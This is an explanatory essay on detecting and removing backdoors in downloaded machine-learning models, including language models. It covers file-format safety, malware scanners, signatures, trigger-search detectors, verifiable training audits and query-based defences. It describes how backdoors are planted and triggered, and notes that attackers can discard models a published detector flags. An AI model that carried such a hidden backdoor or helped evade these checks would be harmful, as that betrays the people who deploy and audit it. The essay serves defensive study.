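Someone who trains a network honestly, using sound code, can be confident that nobody holds the key to a backdoor in it. A recipient of a trained network can keep most malicious code off her computer and can often establish who published a file, but it is much harder for her to tell whether the weights contain a backdoor. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on kinds of backdoor they already knew.

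### Safe formats and file scanners

Most of the malicious uploads on public hubs relied on code that ran on the user's computer, so using a file format that can't contain code helps. Ali and Case note that Safetensors prevents code execution by design, whereas a file in Python's pickle format can run arbitrary code when loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the options in five popular frameworks, and some of those options fall between these extremes.

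| How the recipient loads the model | Protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle file | None | The file can run any code |
| PyTorch, weights only | Accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values | The recipient must get the architecture code separately |
| Keras, safe mode | Blocks Python functions stored in the file | Flaws in the safe mode itself |
| ONNX file | Allows only a fixed set of mathematical operations | An architectural backdoor made of those operations |

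A recipient can't use a file of weights without the model's architecture. If the architecture code comes from the same stranger as the weights, the recipient still has to run that stranger's code, which may contain an architectural backdoor.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in tools advertised as loading complete models securely, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code. They conclude that a file format can't guarantee safe loading by itself. The practitioners they surveyed also tended to trust settings that developers describe as secure.

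A recipient can also scan a file before opening it. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, lists suspicious components in pickle files, and uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Ali and Case tried four scanners on 41 malicious models they had found there. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Ali and Case had found the 41 models with their own tool, so the percentages could be higher or lower on a list that included any malicious models the tool missed.

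Many scanners check models against a list of functions known to be dangerous. A system called PickleBall instead permits only the functions that a given type of model needs. It blocked the malicious files in its evaluation but refused to load 20% of harmless models. Ali and Case's tool tests each model by running it and takes a median of 12.3 seconds. It raised no false alarms on an independent set of models, but it can't detect code that does nothing harmful during the test.

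None of these tools examines what the weights have learned, so a backdoor there could pass all of them.

### What a signature shows

Suppose the bank receives its loan classifier with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the firm's private key signed this file, and nobody has altered it since. But the signature would be just as valid if the firm had planted a backdoor before signing, so the bank can't use it to check how the model was trained.

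*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) makes the same distinction for checksums (file fingerprints like those in the Caffe Model Zoo), signing systems such as Sigstore, and tools that record a model's lineage.

Signatures are still useful against impostors and intruders. The fake Privacy Filter repository could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI. If an intruder had replaced a model on Hugging Face's servers, users could have noticed by checking the developer's signature, as long as the developer kept the private key somewhere else.

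When an intermediary compresses a model, the file changes and the original signature no longer matches. The intermediary can sign the new version, but the recipient then has to trust the intermediary as well. A provenance record can list the original checkpoint, the training data and each later conversion, but the suppliers usually write these entries themselves. The recipient can use their signatures to confirm who made the claims, but not whether the claims are true.

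Signed records show who handled a model, which makes a backdoor easier to trace and could deter suppliers with a reputation to lose.

### Neural Sentinel's verdicts on 22 models

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel, published in November 2026, checks a language model's weights and behaviour for backdoors without needing the trigger in advance. If the recipient has a trusted original, the program first compares the two sets of weights. It then tries rare and special tokens (the units of text a model processes) as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks for output that resembles a command or a request to use a tool. Finally, it labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

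Tanveer reports the verdicts for 22 models:

| True status | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A company that admitted only models with a "clean" verdict would have admitted none of the 22. If it had sent every suspicious model to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have had to check all 17 clean models and the backdoored one for which the program gave an inconclusive result. Tanveer therefore says the results support using the program to gather evidence for an investigation, but not to approve models.

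If the company had instead rejected only the models called "backdoored", it would have admitted all 17 clean models and one of the five backdoored ones. On these figures, a "suspicious" verdict is mildly reassuring. It would reduce the odds of a backdoor by a factor of five, because every clean model received it but only one of the five backdoored models did.

These figures may not apply to other models, because Tanveer had refined the program's rules on the same models, some of which were variants of each other. The samples are also very small. Even with five independent models, four detections would be compatible with any true detection rate from about 28% to 99%. No false alarms among 17 clean models would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%.

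The "backdoored" verdict also depends on the attacker's goal. The detection program gives this verdict when a model produces text such as a request to start an application or download a file. In three of the detected models, the planted behaviour included requests to open Windows Notepad or Calculator, or to download a file. A backdoor that approves a loan or inserts a restaurant's name into an answer would not produce such text.

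A recipient who has a trusted copy of the original model can detect that the weights were changed, but may not be able to tell a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer compared a backdoored model and a harmlessly fine-tuned one with the same original. The largest change in any row of weights was 14.6 standard deviations above the average change in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one.

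### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft released research in 2026 on a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with special tokens from the chat template, the models often reproduced pieces of the examples used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.

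The scanner collects this text, looks for recurring fragments, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact wording, because part of a trigger often works.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It was less reliable for models trained to write insecure code when triggered, whose output varies. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

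Other experiments suggest that the method's results depend on the type of backdoor. When Tanveer tried a similar approach on a model backdoored through poisoned training data, the planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 generated texts, but the trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared when he tried it on a model whose weights he had edited directly.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have triggered the behaviour.

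*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a similar problem with a publicly released trigger scanner. The scanner found no trigger in 18 poisoned models, which misbehaved when given a certain kind of task rather than a special string. It extracted 284 different strings in the experiment, but only 15 looked like triggers, and all 15 came from two control models that had explicit triggers.

Patronus, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, is designed for recipients who fine-tune a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations, so a detector that relies on a backdoor's representation in the original model may miss it later. Patronus instead searches for the trigger words, which stay the same after fine-tuning.

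The defender searches for words that give different texts nearly identical representations, as the triggers in the backdoored BERT do. The defender also assumes that each trigger produces a different representation. After finding the triggers, the defender can block inputs that contain them and train the model not to react to them.

Across 15 pretrained models and nine tasks, Patronus detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors. This is good evidence that it works against this family of attacks, but the search needs access to the weights. It also assumes that triggers have these effects, so the result doesn't show that Patronus would find a backdoor of a different design.

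### Detection rates and impossibility proofs

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on image classifiers in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. Their program examines only the weights in the last layer, where a backdoor often leaves unusually large values for the attacker's chosen class. On a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored models and 20 types of trigger, it detected 97.17% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model.

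Even this false alarm rate would be a problem for a large hub. If one in 1,000 classifiers had a backdoor, then among a million models the program would correctly flag about 972 and wrongly flag about 9,490, so about 9% of its warnings would be right. The program could still be a useful first filter, since reviewers would examine about 10,500 models instead of a million.

These successes are consistent with the proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. Yu and colleagues showed that one test catches many known attacks, but their collection does not include the attacks in the proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing detectors that look for statistical traces would miss their random-feature backdoors.

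A detection rate describes a collection of attacks, not the chance of catching the next attacker, who can download a published detector and discard any model it flags. Ali and Case assume that attackers do this with file scanners, and attackers could do the same with backdoor detectors.

Detectors can still be useful despite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. Those proofs require frozen random layers, obfuscated networks or signals weaker than those in the working experiments, and some apply only when the person checking can't see the weights. No practical method for planting a backdoor in an ordinary downloadable checkpoint has been proven to evade every detector. Less careful attackers may also use an old method that a detector recognizes.

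The Sparse Backdoor would be a good test of Yu and colleagues' program because it changes the layer that the program examines. Choudhary and colleagues tried three detectors, but not this program.

### Checking the training itself

A customer can ask for evidence that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, instead of inspecting the finished weights. This evidence could be a cryptographic proof, which the customer can check without repeating the computation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove that VGG-11, an image classifier, had been trained on a single batch of 16 inputs. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take about 48 days.

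Trusted hardware is another option. The supplier trains the model in a protected part of a chip, which issues a certificate for the computation. This also slows training, and an attacker who extracts the secret key from even one such chip can break the guarantee.

Srivastava and colleagues propose an audit instead. The supplier shares the data, settings and random numbers, and if the customer becomes suspicious, an independent auditor repeats the training. The supplier and auditor each save fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals and combine these in pairs until they have a single fingerprint for the whole run. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare smaller and smaller parts of the run. With 1,024 saved points, they need about ten rounds to find the first interval where the results differ. A judge can then rerun just that interval to see who is right.

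An honest auditor may get slightly different weights on another type of chip. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and training can turn the resulting tiny differences into large ones.

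To prevent this, the supplier and auditor calculate with extra digits and round after each intermediate step, which removes most of the differences between their results. If a result lies close to the boundary between two rounded values, the supplier also records the direction of rounding so that the auditor can round the same way.

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. An earlier method that compares saved weights would have needed more than 140 times as much storage.

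The audit still requires someone to repeat the training, which is expensive for a customer who outsourced it for lack of computing power. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 model they tested.

Verification also has to cover the random numbers. If the dishonest firm plants the cosine backdoor and gives the auditor the same tampered numbers, the auditor will reproduce the backdoored network and report that everything matches. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to prevent this: the customer can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can draw them together.

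In a joint draw, each party chooses a random string and commits to it before seeing the others' strings. Suppose two servers choose 0110 and 1010. After revealing their strings, they write 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1100. One honest server is enough to make the result random, as long as the others can't change or withhold their choices after seeing its string. A joint draw could also help people who download a checkpoint long after training, since they can't supply random numbers for a finished run.

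These methods work best when the customer knows exactly what she wants and only needs someone else's computers. Goldwasser and colleagues say the problem is considerably harder when the supplier also provides the expertise. A verifier can confirm that the firm followed a procedure, but that is of little use to the bank if the firm wrote the backdoor into the procedure. The firm could do this by choosing an architecture with a hidden detector, adding poisoned examples or starting from a backdoored checkpoint.

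### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A recipient could also try to remove a backdoor from every model without first checking whether it has one. Fine-tuning is the most familiar method, but it works only if the new training changes the weights that the backdoor uses and the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Compression can also fail if the attacker has prepared for it. Rounding the weights to four bits stopped the planted output every time in Tanveer's tests, but Zhan and colleagues' attacks began to work only after compression. A recipient who doesn't know which attack was used can't assume that either method will help.

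Adding noise to the input has a more predictable effect. Suppose an applicant can get a loan approved by choosing the right last two digits of the amount. The bank could make 100 copies of each application, replace those digits with random ones in each copy, and use the classifier's most common answer. The applicant's choice of digits would then have no effect.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds noise to a model's inputs, and show that it needs a known limit on how much the attacker changes the input. Suppose a bank uses this defence on a model that an outside firm trained to assess applications. If the firm knows what noise the bank adds, it can put the trigger in the thousands digit of an amount rather than in the smaller digits. Noise large enough to disrupt that trigger would also affect decisions on honest applications.

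Adding noise to an input also doesn't help if the model gives the wrong answer for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a supplier can corrupt the model's answers to every input close to one he has chosen. For example, he could make a tax authority's model approve a favoured person's return and all slight variations of it. The model would then give the same wrong answer for the noisy copies, and its overall accuracy would hardly change.

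Their alternative is to query the model on random inputs far from the original input and use the mathematical structure of the task to work out the answer. Suppose the correct loan score is close to a linear function of the application's n numbers. To score an application, the bank draws two random applications that lie on a straight line with it. The bank has the model score these two, then extrapolates along the line to get the original application's score.

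Suppose the random applications are 9 and 10 units away and receive scores of 4.8 and 5.0. The score rises by 0.2 per unit, so the original application should score 3.0. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Each random application, on its own, follows the ordinary distribution, so an accurate model will usually score it correctly, even if the supplier has corrupted everything near the original.

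The method amplifies small errors. If the model's two scores were both 4.9, each only 0.1 off, the estimate would be 4.9 instead of 3.0. The theorem therefore requires the model's error on most inputs to be at most about 1/(20n) of the error the bank can accept in the final answer. But the number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the bank needs no labelled examples, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

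A second method rebuilds the whole classifier. Suppose an application consists of 1,000 fields that are each +1 or −1, and the correct decision is whichever sign is more common among three of them. This rule can be written as

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Any model that is accurate enough must contain these four terms with substantial weight, whatever backdoor the supplier has added. An algorithm can identify the terms by querying the model, and the bank can then estimate their coefficients from its own labelled data. The bank uses the supplier's model only to find out which terms matter. The theorem covers rules with a limited number of such terms, including shallow decision trees.

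When this second method's assumptions hold, the bank gets essentially the same classifier whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. The bank doesn't have to trust the supplier, and it can check the accuracy requirement with a modest number of labelled examples. Both methods need only queries to the model, so a customer can use them on a model that the supplier hosts.

The assumptions are that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a rule with a few important terms, and, for the main theorems, that inputs are uniformly distributed. Real loan applications are not uniformly distributed, since income, address and requested amount tend to be correlated. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies a different model of defence, in which the attacker chooses the data distribution but the input to be classified is random. It finds that defence is possible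 in some cases but not others.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work in practice. People often use neural networks because they don't know a simple formula for the right answer, and the theorems offer no guarantee for those tasks. If the bank knows that its decisions are nearly linear, it may find it easier to collect the examples and train a small model itself.
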